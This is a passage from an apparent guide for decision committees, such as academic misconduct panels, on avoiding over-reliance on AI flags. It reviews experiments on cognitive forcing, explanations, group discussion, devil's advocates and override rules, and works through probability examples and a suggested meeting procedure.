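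In Buçinca and colleagues' online experiment, 199 people looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from a list of about ten, and then chose a replacement. A simulated AI was right on three-quarters of the meals and overlooked the main source of carbohydrates in the rest. Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Under the forcing designs, people either answered first and could then revise, had to click a button to see the suggestion, or had to wait 30 seconds for it.

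| Share choosing the right ingredient to remove | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with explanation and forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing undid slightly less than half of the damage from wrong advice. It did not make people more accurate overall, which implies that they also followed the AI less when it was right. By subtraction, their accuracy on meals where the AI was right was about 67%, compared with 72% without forcing, although a gap that small could be chance. A misconduct panel might accept this trade-off because a wrongful finding usually does more harm than a missed case, but a team screening for a treatable disease might not.

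The three forcing designs had similar results, so the experiment does not show that answering first is the best one. People also tended to like and trust the system less in the conditions where they better resisted its errors, so members may complain about a procedure that works. Among people who enjoy effortful thinking (a trait psychologists call need for cognition), forcing raised the share of fully correct answers on meals where the AI was wrong from 2% to 11%. Among the rest, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which may be chance.

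### A trial in which judging first did not help

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues reported the least encouraging trial in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (*npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026). They asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half of the participants, chosen at random, saw the AI's classification before they heard each recording. The others listened, gave a classification and a confidence rating, saw the AI's answer, and then classified the sound again, with as many replays as they wanted.

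The researchers told both groups that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had set its answers to be right in 90% of the first ten cases, 60% of the next ten, then 50%, then none. In the last block they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as a further clue that something was wrong. Accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Judging first made no difference overall, and in the last block the group that judged first got 52% right, against 65% for the group that saw the AI first.

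That gap is weak evidence that judging first does harm. The two groups' scores changed differently over the four blocks, and this result was statistically significant. But each group had only 24 people, and their scores varied so much that the 12.5-point difference in the last block has a standard error of about 7 and could easily be due to chance.

In the group that judged first, accuracy before seeing the AI's answer did not fall detectably across the four blocks, and from the second block onward it was higher than accuracy afterwards. Participants had judged the sounds reasonably well and then abandoned correct answers. Their confidence in their first answers also fell faster than their trust in the AI. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when asked directly about changes. Schlicker and colleagues suspect that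 the 96% figure led people to doubt themselves instead of the machine. Like most committees, the participants were not told who was right when they disagreed with the AI, so a run of machine errors would have looked the same to them as a run of their own.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In both, people who had help from a wrong AI did worse than people who had no AI, whether or not they had to think first. The studies differ in how much having to think first protected people. The most likely reason is that people in one study were better able to judge the cases without the AI. A member whose first judgement is little better than a guess has no reason to stick to it when the flag disagrees. Berger and colleagues found something similar when they compared separate judgement with AI advice that came with explanations. Separate judgement did worse only in some comparisons on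 fake hotel reviews, which people working alone identified correctly 51% of the time.

Ability can't be the whole explanation, because the physicians had it and stopped using it. Someone who doubts the AI's answer about a meal can look at the photograph again and see the rice that the AI missed. A physician who thinks they heard a murmur has only an impression to set against a machine with a reported accuracy of 96%. Forcing may therefore work best when members can point to something that shows the flag is wrong, such as a dated draft. Neither study tested this directly, but it would fit another failure. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes how Vejandla and colleagues tried three kinds of forcing with 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and none reduced the bias that the AI's recommendations introduced.

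Making people write something is not enough by itself. In *AI Watchdog*'s experiment, 150 people used a chatbot that tried to steer their choices, for example towards a particular hotel. They followed its steering 71.7% of the time with no warning, 53.7% with an alert they could dismiss, and 63.0% with an alert that required a written reply. The written-reply alert was not a reliable improvement on no warning. With 30 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest benefit from writing, but it gives no reason to expect a large one.

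A committee can test whether judging cases before seeing the flag suits its work by giving members some old cases with known answers and no flags. If members do little better than chance, the institution should focus on getting better evidence. Once the procedure is running, the secretary can compare members' decisions before and after they see the flag. If members almost always drop their first view when the flag contradicts it, step 3 has become a formality.

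### Probability, category or recommended action

A system can show the same output as "70% risk", "high risk" or "refer to the panel". The last contains a value judgement about how many false accusations are acceptable for each detected case. *Owning Decisions* therefore sees an advantage in systems that describe the case and leave the action to people, though it adds that descriptions are not neutral either. Somebody chose to have the software assess the risk of violence rather than, say, the need for care.

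*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of presenting an AI's output to 438 clinicians and 516 other people. Participants read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line and decided whether to send medical help or the police. Some received a recommendation from the AI ("our model thinks you should call for police help"), while others received a description ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence"). The researchers had trained one version of the model to suggest the police more often for Black or Muslim men.

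Without AI, neither the clinicians nor the other participants showed a detectable bias. When the biased model made recommendations, clinicians' odds of calling the police were 54% higher for a Black man than for a white man, and 49% higher for a Muslim man than for one whose religion the summary did not mention. The other participants showed similar gaps. When the same model only described the risk, the gaps disappeared.

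However, describing the risk instead of recommending an action also reduced the unbiased model's influence. Its recommendation to call the police multiplied clinicians' odds of doing so by 2.7, and its description by only 1.6. Among the non-clinicians, the description had no detectable effect. Wording may not explain the whole difference, because the recommending model always displayed something, while the describing model displayed nothing when it detected no risk, and people may overlook a blank space. Even so, a recommendation is riskier than a description for a committee that does not know how good its software is.

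A probability tells members more than a category does, if it means what they think it means. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment in which showing a model's confidence helped people match their trust to its reliability. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, though, a message about the AI's uncertainty did not detectably improve on an explanation alone. Reliable confidence figures are also harder to compute for language models than for older predictive systems, according to Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues' *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (2025). The secretary could replace a detector's "98%" with a count such as "of every 78 essays flagged here, about 40 are AI-written", and say where the numbers came from and when. The source and date matter because a system's performance can change, as in the heart-sound trial, where the 96% described validation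 results that the failing system no longer matched.

Categories are quick to read, but they hide how close a case was to the cut-off. If findings are much more common just above the line between "medium" and "high" than just below it, although the cases look alike, members are deciding by the label. If members misread a probability, the error shows up in the minutes, usually as a statement that the panel was 98% certain.

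### When an explanation helps

Explanations can make people more willing to accept wrong recommendations, according to *AI Watchdog*, although institutions often ask for software that explains its recommendations, hoping this will help members spot bad reasoning. *Who Does What?*, a review of how people use language models in decisions, cites work by Steyvers and colleagues in which explanations led users to overestimate how accurate the answers were. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people seldom examine each explanation and instead take its presence as a sign of competence. Their result of 8% against 49% does not prove this, because it compares an AI that gave explanations with no AI, and an AI without explanations might have done as much damage.

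*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) argues that people weigh effort against benefit, and check an explanation when doing so takes less effort than the alternatives. In its experiments, explanations reduced over-reliance when the task was hard to do alone and the explanation was easy to understand. When the researchers made the explanations harder to follow, people used them less and over-relied more. A bonus for correct answers also reduced over-reliance, so over-reliance is partly a choice about how much effort to make.

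A committee can assess an explanation by asking what a member would do with it. A plagiarism report that prints the student's paragraph beside its source is easy to check, since the member only has to compare two texts. A detector that highlights sentences as "AI-like" gives members nothing to compare them with, so they learn only which sentences the software highlighted. If the reasons in a committee's decisions repeat the software's phrases, members have probably relied on the explanation instead of checking for themselves.

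Explanations usually cover only the machine's answer. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-driven decision support* (2023) makes this objection to cognitive forcing as well, because people who have to think for themselves still get no help with the other options. The secretary can partly fix this by listing the evidence the committee should expect under each possible finding. For example, if the student wrote the essay, there should be drafts, and the student should be able to explain the argument.

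### Averaging with the algorithm

Once members have their own estimate and the algorithm's, they have to combine them. Many people do it like this:

final estimate = w × algorithm's estimate + (1 − w) × own estimate

The weight w stays about the same from case to case. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* calls this naïve advice-weighting. In its first experiment, people predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help, and sometimes had useful information that the algorithm lacked. Their fixed weights increased prediction error by 20% to 61%. They followed the algorithm too closely when their extra information was valuable, and not closely enough when it wasn't.

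Suppose a panel member averages their own estimate with the flag's, and a properly calculated flag puts the chance that an essay is AI-written at 80%. If the member has only a hunch about the style and says 40%, the average is 60%, even though the hunch deserved little weight. If the member instead learns that the student wrote the essay in a supervised room without a computer, and says 1%, the average is about 40%. That is absurd, because the evidence about the room should have settled the matter.

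A better method is to start from the algorithm's estimate and move away from it only for information the algorithm lacked. Suppose it gives an 80% chance that a student used AI, which is odds of 4 to 1. If the student produces dated drafts, and such drafts are ten times as common among honest students as among those who used AI, the odds become 4 to 10, or 29%. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* reports a further experiment in which people were steered towards using only their private information to depart from the algorithm, and prediction error fell by 34%. Telling people which inputs the algorithm used, without explaining how it worked, reduced error by 25%. For many committees, a list of inputs may be the most useful explanation a vendor can give.

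It also guards against counting evidence twice. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes a study by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues in which radiologists gave an AI's information too little weight compared with their own and ignored the overlap between the two. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) calls ignoring such an overlap "correlation neglect".

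This method is in some tension with judging first, because judging first leaves each member with two numbers they may be tempted to average. Step 3 therefore asks members for their evidence as well as their decision. When the secretary releases the flag, members can cross out the evidence the algorithm had already used and see what is left.

### Adding unflagged cases

If the agenda contains only flagged cases, members know that every case on it was flagged. The secretary can make the flag harder to infer by adding some unflagged cases and withholding the software's verdict on every case until members have recorded a view. Members would also see how often ordinary students have patchy notes or garbled references. None of the trials above tested this approach on a committee, so the argument for it rests on logic.

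A small sample of unflagged essays will not measure omission errors well. In the example of 1,000 essays, 50 of them AI-written, a detector with a 4% false positive rate leaves 922 unflagged, of which ten are AI-written. A sample of 50 unflagged essays would contain, on average, about 0.5 AI-written essays. Reviewing the sample also takes members' time, and it would be unfair to investigate a student whom nobody suspected. Using anonymous essays from earlier years avoids this unfairness, as long as the institution agrees beforehand that nothing will happen to their writers. If a committee finds against these essays nearly as often as against the flagged ones, its other evidence does not distinguish the two groups.

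## Running the discussion so that members do not all follow the flag

After members record their own views, they still have to reach a decision together. Institutions often count on this discussion to catch a wrong flag. That works when members make different mistakes, because one can notice what another misses, but a flag they have all seen can lead them to make the same mistake.

### When extra members stop helping

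Suppose that five members decide by majority vote and that each is right in 70% of cases. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three of them are right is:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.837

If five committee members judge cases independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right in 83.7% of cases. Now suppose that all five see a flag that is right in 80% of cases, and that each member independently follows it half the time and otherwise judges the case as before. When the flag is right, each member is right 85% of the time (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7). When it is wrong, each is right only 35% of the time (0.5 × 0.7). The majority is then right 97.3% of the time when the flag is right and 23.5% of the time when it is wrong, or 82.6% overall.

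The committee's overall accuracy falls by only about one percentage point, but its accuracy on the cases that the flag gets wrong falls from 83.7% to 23.5%. The members may not notice, because each member's individual accuracy has risen from 70% to 75%.

One person who followed the flag half the time would catch 35% of its errors, which is more than the committee catches. Majority voting strengthens whichever view members are more likely to take, and when the flag is wrong, they are more likely to accept it than to catch the error. A committee of nine would catch only 17% of errors. In this example, adding members stops helping against wrong flags once each member follows the flag more than about 29% of the time.

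The example assumes that members are equally able, that they decide separately whether to follow the flag, and that they judge the cases it gets wrong as accurately as the others. The last assumption is optimistic, because an essay with unusually predictable wording may mislead both a detector and a reader. Members also talk before they vote, so they may not decide separately.

If the members vote without seeing the flag, the committee does better to combine their votes with it, using the odds rule, than to ignore it. The odds that the flag is right start at 4 to 1. Each vote against it multiplies them by 3/7, and each vote for it by 7/3. After a 3–2 vote against the flag, the odds are still 12 to 7 in its favor, but after a 4–1 vote against it, they are about 3 to 1 against it. The committee should therefore overturn the flag when at least four of the five members disagree with it.

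| How the committee decides | Right when the flag is right | Right when the flag is wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, no flag | 83.7% | 83.7% | 83.7% |
| Majority vote, each member following the flag half the time | 97.3% | 23.5% | 82.6% |
| Flag alone | 100% | 0% | 80.0% |
| Votes cast without the flag, which stands unless four disagree | 96.9% | 52.8% | 88.1% |

No committee knows its members' accuracy well enough to use "four out of five" as a rule, and a committee that considers a wrongful finding worse than a missed case should overturn the flag more readily. Still, the method in the last row does better than the one in the second, with the same flag and the same people, because the members' judgements stay separate from the flag until someone combines them.

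### A second person at the controls

Skitka's report to NASA includes a direct test of whether a second person catches a computer's mistakes. It used the flight simulator in which students working alone had earlier followed about two-thirds of the wrong instructions. This time 48 students worked alone and 96 in pairs, again with six unannounced events and six wrong instructions.

In each pair, one student was the pilot, who handled the joystick and pressed all the buttons. The other was the co-pilot, who shared responsibility for watching the instruments but also had 75 multiplication problems to solve. The experimenters told some crews that they could check the aid's instructions against the instruments, and told others that they had to. A third group also had to check, but first learned that people over-rely on such aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid them. Half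 of all crews saw the word "Verify" with every instruction.

Neither a second person nor the "Verify" prompt made a detectable difference to either kind of error. The training did affect commission errors. Out of a possible six, crews told they could check made 3.84, those told they must check made 3.31, and those taught about the two errors made 2.59. Omission errors averaged 1.85 and did not change detectably with training either. One plausible reason is that trained people know to check an instruction, but nothing prompts them to check when the aid gives no instruction.

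With about 32 crews in each set and the spread of scores given, the gap between 3.31 and 2.59 could be chance, even though the crews who learned about the errors did significantly better than both other sets, according to the report. The study could also have missed a modest benefit from the second person, such as half an error per crew.

The co-pilots also had less power than committee members, since they could not press a button, and they had other work to do. They were more like panel members who read the papers for the next case and leave the current one to the colleague who prepared it. Skitka discusses social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group than alone. In an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski, people in groups of three thought of 75% as many uses for an object as they did alone, and the groups made more than twice as many errors when watching for brief flashes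 on a screen. On a misconduct panel, all five members may assume that someone else has compared the student's drafts with the essay. The chair can prevent this by assigning each check to a named member, who reports the result to the meeting.

### Groups that followed the AI more

Only one person acted in the crew study. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested groups whose members had to agree. The 326 participants, recruited online, read short profiles of real American defendants and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. Each profile listed eight facts, such as age, race, earlier crimes and the current charge, and came with a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that several American states have used.

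Everyone first practiced alone on a set of cases and learned the right answers, so they had some idea of how often the AI was wrong. Then 93 people judged six new cases alone. The others judged six cases in 92 groups of two or three, using a chatroom to reach a unanimous decision.

| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the AI's prediction | 60% | 73% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |
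| Rejected the AI when it was right | 37% | 24% |
| Correct decisions | 55.3% | 57.8% |

The first three differences are statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance. The groups over-relied more and under-relied less, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

If individuals follow a wrong prediction 53% of the time, a majority of three such people would follow it about 55% of the time, well short of the groups' 68%. Something about deciding together must have added the rest. Judging by the chat logs, it may have been the way members used the AI's prediction in discussion. Many groups started by saying whether they agreed with the AI, and some members repeated its prediction later in case the others had forgotten it. When one group was stuck, a member proposed that they "just go with the machine". The chatroom may have encouraged this, because its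 first message was always an automated post giving the AI's prediction.

Using the AI to break a tie counts its prediction twice, because the prediction has already influenced both sides of the disagreement, so it is not a neutral way to decide.

Another group rejected the AI's prediction. One member wrote that the case could go either way and that the machine predicted reoffending. A second objected that this was only the defendant's second offense and that the first had been as a juvenile, and the other two agreed at once. Chiang and colleagues suspect that groups accept the AI's answer when members hold weak and conflicting views, and reject it when one member has a strong objection. That is a guess from chat logs, but it fits the finding that people who correctly rejected a wrong prediction were more confident when they had decided in groups than when they had decided alone (4.09 against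 3.81 on a five-point scale).

The mix of members may matter too. The researchers used an earlier set of cases to measure how much each person's predictions depended on a defendant's race and the seriousness of the charge. The 13 groups whose members differed sharply on this followed the AI 60% of the time, compared with 75% for the other 79 groups. The 13 groups were not detectably more accurate, though, and are too few to support a firm conclusion.

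Individuals were 14 percentage points less accurate about Black defendants than about white ones, while for groups the gap was 1.8 points. Groups and individuals did not reliably differ on any of the study's other measures of fair treatment.

We can't assume that an experienced panel would also follow a wrong flag 68% of the time, because the participants were anonymous strangers with no special knowledge. In a pilot study, people without the AI got only 47.5% of the cases right. A majority vote improves on its members only if they are right more often than not, so these groups had little skill to combine. They got 57.8% of cases right, about what the AI would have scored alone (56.7% on the pool of cases). The comparison between groups and individuals was also not fully random, because 22 of the 93 individuals had been waiting for groups that never formed. Still, the experiment shows that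 discussing a case does not by itself stop a group from following a wrong flag.

### Child protection teams that gained from a score

The best evidence from real committees is more encouraging. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) describes a randomized trial in a Colorado county where teams of about five social workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The trial covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. For randomly chosen families, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely each child was to enter foster care within two years. For the rest, the team worked as usual.

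Children whose teams could see the score went on to have 21% fewer hospital admissions involving injuries, though this narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068). An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which just meets the threshold (p = 0.046). The researchers had specified the six measures in advance, but not the index. All six moved in the right direction, so there is fairly good evidence of a benefit, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

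The teams seem to have got this result by choosing better among children with similar scores. They did not get it by following the score, since they investigated about 30% of reports with or without it and investigated high-scoring children no more often than before. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when they had the score, compared with 6% without it. Children the teams decided not to investigate also came to somewhat less harm afterwards, though this evidence is weaker.

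The meeting notes offer a possible explanation. Teams that had the score were slightly more likely to mention siblings or custody, and whether a concern was new or old. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers from piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on how the latest report fitted into it. The benefit appeared almost entirely in complex cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. In Chiang and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, uncertainty was a reason to let the AI decide.

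Several differences could account for this. The social workers were experienced, while the online participants had practiced on a handful of profiles. The workers also had the new allegation, whereas the score was calculated only from past records. They knew this, and their training had included examples in which the score should not determine the decision. A clear allegation of sexual abuse requires an investigation even if the family has no history, and a high score does not justify one if the new report describes nothing that legally counts as abuse or neglect.

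The teams also used the score differently. They heard the whole allegation read aloud before anyone looked up the score. Consulting it was voluntary, although their notes show that they did so in at least 73% of decisions. The score was a prediction and came with no recommended action. The trial did not vary any of these features, so it cannot show which of them mattered.

Chiang and colleagues compared groups with individuals when everyone had the AI, whereas Grimon and Mills, in the Colorado trial, compared teams that had a score with teams that did not. Both findings could hold for the same committee, since it might decide better with a flag than without one and still miss more of the flag's errors than a person working alone would. The Colorado trial did not measure how often teams followed a misleading score. Larger teams did not benefit detectably more from the score, but the researchers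 had not assigned team sizes at random.

### A procedure for the meeting

Members who have followed the steps in the previous section arrive with two written decisions, one from before they saw the flag and one from after. The meeting can then run as follows:

1. The secretary says whether any member's first decision went against the flag, but not whose or how many.
2. Members take turns to describe the evidence behind their first decision. They speak in random order, except that the chair goes last.
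3. The committee discusses the points on which members differ, and only then the flag and its error rates.
4. If no first decision went against the flag, one member presents the case against it before the vote.
5. Members vote again, separately and in writing.

The argument for keeping the first decisions secret comes from research on conformity. In Solomon Asch's experiments, people made an easy visual judgment after everyone else in the room had given the same wrong answer, and they gave that answer too in 37% of trials. Psychologists say people conform because they want to fit in or because they assume that the others know better. Secrecy deals with the wish to fit in. Withholding the count should make members less likely to assume that the others know better, since a member who hears "four to one" may give way before anyone has explained anything. None of the studies in this section compared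 secret votes with open ones, so this step rests on older research and on the arithmetic above.

### Who speaks first

The order of speaking matters because of cascades, in which each person sensibly goes along with earlier speakers and so hides what they know. In the earlier example, the flag is right 80% of the time and each member is right 70% of the time. If the first speaker privately thinks the flag is wrong, the odds rule still gives it a 63% chance of being right (12 to 7), so the speaker supports it. The second speaker learns nothing from this, because the first would have supported the flag either way. The second speaker is then in the same position, and so is everyone after them. All five could privately doubt the flag and still uphold it unanimously, although their combined doubts would cut its chance of being right to about 5%.

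The problem in this example is that members were asked for verdicts that already included the flag, not that anyone was lazy or timid. Step 2 therefore asks for each member's first decision and the evidence behind it. This also counters shared-information bias, a group's tendency to spend its time on what everyone already knows. Every member has seen the flag, but perhaps only one has noticed that a draft is dated three weeks before the deadline. The chair goes last because members may be reluctant to contradict the person who runs the meeting. This advice is based on common sense, and the experiments didn't test it because their groups had no chairs.

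*Competent but Rigid* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial of a similar procedure. Ten committees, each made up of two English teachers and an AI member with its own vote, ranked three student essays. A researcher secretly controlled when the AI spoke, but its scores came from a real model. The committees used the nominal group technique, a standard method for giving members an equal say. Each member spent up to 15 minutes reading and scoring the essays in silence. Members then presented their rankings in random order, with three minutes each, discussed them for up to 15 minutes, and voted separately. The study did not compare this procedure with an ordinary discussion, so it shows that the procedure is workable but not that it reduces over-reliance.

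Two details of the design are worth copying. People in early trials complained that the AI's blunt conclusions sounded like a "reference answer". The researchers then had it indicate when two essays were too close to call, and a secretary who introduces a flag can likewise say when a case near the cut-off is too close to call. The system also compared its scores with each teacher's, listed the disagreements, and used the list to raise questions when the conversation paused. A secretary can draw up such a list from members' first decisions, which would give the committee a starting point other than the flag.

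### An assigned opponent

A devil's advocate is someone assigned to argue against the view a group is about to adopt. None of the studies here gave a committee one, human or AI. The closest evidence comes from two of the studies, which tested what happens when people deciding alone receive conflicting advice.

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, had each participant make 50 predictions with advice from one, three or five AIs. Participants predicted a person's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. Each AI was right in 70% of cases. People did better with three AIs than with one on two of the three tasks, but five did not improve results further. An institution that plans to run every essay through five detectors should not expect this to improve its panel's decisions much.

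When all three AIs agreed, people found it hard to hold out against them. The table shows what happened when someone's first answer differed from the AIs' majority view.

| Task | AIs wrong: kept own right answer | AIs right: switched to their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Income, AIs unanimous | 21% | 90% |
| Income, AIs split 2–1 | 60% | 46% |
| Reoffending, AIs unanimous | 42% | 54% |
| Reoffending, AIs split 2–1 | 75% | 31% |
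| Dating, AIs unanimous | 32% | 59% |
| Dating, AIs split 2–1 | 65% | 37% |

When a single AI dissented, people were much more willing to keep a correct answer but much less willing to accept a correction. The researchers did not randomize when the AIs disagreed, so part of the difference may come from the cases themselves, since AIs tend to split on harder ones. With five AIs, a 3–2 split left people less confident, and their final answers were not detectably more accurate than their first ones.

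Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, controlled how often a second adviser disagreed with an AI. In their first experiment, 428 people judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with help from an AI that classified 15 of them correctly. Some also saw another person's judgement of each review. This second opinion reduced over-reliance on the AI and increased under-reliance, and both effects were larger when the other person disagreed with the AI more often. Overall accuracy did not change significantly, and people took longer to decide.

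The people whose opinions clashed most with the AI's agreed with it on only 30% of the reviews. Since the AI was right on three-quarters of the reviews, these people can have been right on at most 55%. A devil's advocate who opposes every flag will likewise be wrong most of the time if most flags are right. Lu and colleagues identify disagreement with correct recommendations as a main reason second opinions did not help more. In a further experiment with 336 people, some could ask for a second opinion whenever they wanted. Those who did so at least once over-relied on the AI less without under-relying on it more, but only when the second opinions usually agreed with the AI. People who choose to ask may also differ from those who don't.

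An institution should therefore assign an opponent only when nobody's first decision went against the flag. If somebody did disagree, the committee already has a real objection to examine. The role should rotate so that colleagues don't learn to ignore one person. The opponent should look for evidence, because everyone knows that they would have objected whatever the file contained, and so the objection is worth nothing as a vote. The search may find something the others missed, such as earlier essays in the same style or a fault in the transcript of a viva, but an honest search that finds nothing is also informative.

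A language model could write the case against the flag. In another of Lu and colleagues' experiments, with 516 people, second opinions had similar effects whether participants believed they came from a person or from another AI. A case written by a model might therefore be as persuasive as one written by a person, including when the flag is right. A member would have to check the model's claims against the file, or the committee would be weighing one unchecked output against another.

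### The final vote

Members vote separately at the end so that they can change their minds without announcing it, or hold out without defending themselves again. Teams that must decide unanimously, like those in Colorado, can still take a written vote first to find out whether they really agree.

The committee should decide in advance how to resolve a tied vote, and it should not use the flag as the tiebreaker. On a misconduct panel, where the institution bears the burden of proof, a tie means no finding. A hiring panel has no such rule, but it can send both applications to another reader who has not seen the ranking.

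## Writing the rule for departing from the flag

The institution's rules determine how much the committee must explain when it records its decision after the final vote. If members can uphold a flag by ticking a box but must write a page to reject one, they have a reason to uphold it that has nothing to do with the evidence.

Institutions mainly use five kinds of rule. Free override lets members depart from the flag without giving a reason. The Colorado child protection teams came close to this, since their score carried no recommendation to depart from. A second kind requires reasons for overrides only. Since 2011, Kentucky judges have had to give a reason for departing from certain bail recommendations, although a few words are enough. A stricter kind requires reasons for every decision. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) mentions instructors in Australia who have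 students log each AI output they accept or reject, with 50 to 75 words of justification. A fourth kind requires approval for overrides. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child abuse hotline need a supervisor's approval to dismiss a report with a very high risk score. Finally, an institution can forbid overrides, so that the flag decides. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) points out that policies calling for "meaningful" human oversight require that people be able to override the algorithm, which rules out this option.

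### What disagreement costs a member

Suppose a member thinks the flag is wrong with probability p, and that upholding a wrong flag and overriding a right one would each cause a loss of 10 units. The expected loss is 10p from upholding the flag and 10(1 − p) from overriding it, so the member should override if p is above 0.50.

Now add 10 units of blame for an error made against the flag, because people will ask why the committee ignored a warning. Add 1 unit of effort for writing the reasons that an override requires. The member will then override only if:

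20 × (1 − p) + 1 < 10 × p

So p must exceed 21/30, or 0.70. A member who thinks the flag is 60% likely to be wrong will now uphold it. In 100 such cases, the committee would make 60 errors instead of 40.

If upholding the flag also requires written reasons, the extra unit appears on both sides and cancels out, but the threshold falls only to 0.67 because the blame remains. The table gives the threshold under each rule. For the supervisor's approval, it assumes that asking takes 3 units of effort, that the supervisor takes any blame, and that both people judge the case alike.

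| Rule | Threshold without extra blame | Threshold with 10 units of blame |
|---|---|---|
| Free override | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Reasons for overrides only | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Reasons for every decision | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Supervisor's approval | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| No override | None | None |

The units are invented, and the thresholds depend only on their relative size. If writing reasons took 5 units instead of 1, a one-sided requirement would raise the threshold to 0.75 even without any blame, so the length of the form matters. Getting a supervisor's approval takes more effort than writing a short note, but a member who can pass the blame upwards may override more readily than one who has to sign the reasons alone. The supervisor then has the same motive to avoid blame by refusing.

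On a misconduct panel, a one-sided rule can reverse the burden of proof. If the panel must be satisfied that misconduct is more likely than not, it should clear the student once p reaches 0.50. With a threshold of 0.70, the student has to convince members that the flag is at least 70% likely to be wrong, although nothing in the regulations requires this. The threshold is also too high if the panel considers a wrongful finding three times as bad as a missed case. It should then be 0.25, but the blame and the one-sided rule raise it to 0.42.

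### The recommendation as a reference point

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) turns this idea into a general model. An algorithm recommends either a safe action or a risky one, such as jailing or releasing a defendant, and a person then chooses between them. Errors carry their ordinary losses, and the person suffers an additional loss for an error made against the recommendation. With all these losses set at 10, the model's formula gives the same threshold of 0.67.

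There are two proposed explanations for the additional loss, one institutional and one psychological. Departing from a recommendation may trigger an audit or a public backlash. People also tend to judge outcomes against a reference point and to feel losses more strongly than equal gains, and a recommendation can become that reference point. If so, some of the pressure to follow the recommendation would remain even in an institution that never blamed anyone.

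A simple example from their paper can be used to work out the harm. The person and the algorithm each see a random number between 0 and 1, and the case is a bad one if the two numbers add up to at least 1. Suppose that the algorithm flags a case whenever its own number is above one half, which makes 75% of its flags right. The person sees the flag but not the algorithm's number. With each error costing 10 units, the results for every 100 flagged cases would be:

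| | No extra blame | 10 units of blame |
|---|---|---|
| Flags overridden | 25.0 | 16.7 |
| Right flags overridden | 6.3 | 2.8 |
| Wrong flags upheld | 6.3 | 11.1 |
| All errors | 12.5 | 13.9 |

Blame raises the total number of errors only slightly, so an institution that counts all errors together might not notice that the committee upholds nearly twice as many wrong flags. The committee also makes fewer of the errors that attract blame, which may look like an improvement.

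McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that an algorithm should give a particular recommendation less often if people are reluctant to override it, and that it can give none in uncertain cases. Withholding a recommendation loses some information, but it lets people use their own knowledge without a penalty for disagreeing. A committee's secretary could, for example, report a score near the cut-off as "no recommendation".

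### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

The model is only theory, and it is hard to test because institutions usually introduce predictions and recommendations together. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studies an exception in Kentucky. After an arrest there, a court officer described the case to a judge by phone, usually within a day, and the judge set bail in a few minutes. A checklist scored each defendant from 0 to 24, and the officer could tell the judge whether the score meant low (0–5), moderate (6–13) or high risk (14 or more). In June 2011, a new law added a recommendation to release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money, which Albright calls lenient bail. The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, and the checklist stayed the same.

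Albright examined about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. After judges began receiving the new recommendations, the rate of lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31%, among low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, with no similar rise among high-risk defendants. Judges could already learn the risk level before the change, which suggests that the recommendations affected decisions by more than the information they carried.

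A second comparison focused on cases near the cut-off. After the law, defendants with 13 points were 12.7 percentage points more likely to receive lenient bail than those with 14. The gap was already 6.5 percentage points before the law, because judges heard "moderate" for one group and "high" for the other, and because more of those with 14 points had a previous felony conviction. The gap grew by 6.2 percentage points, which is about 40% of the 16% rate of lenient bail among defendants with 14 points.

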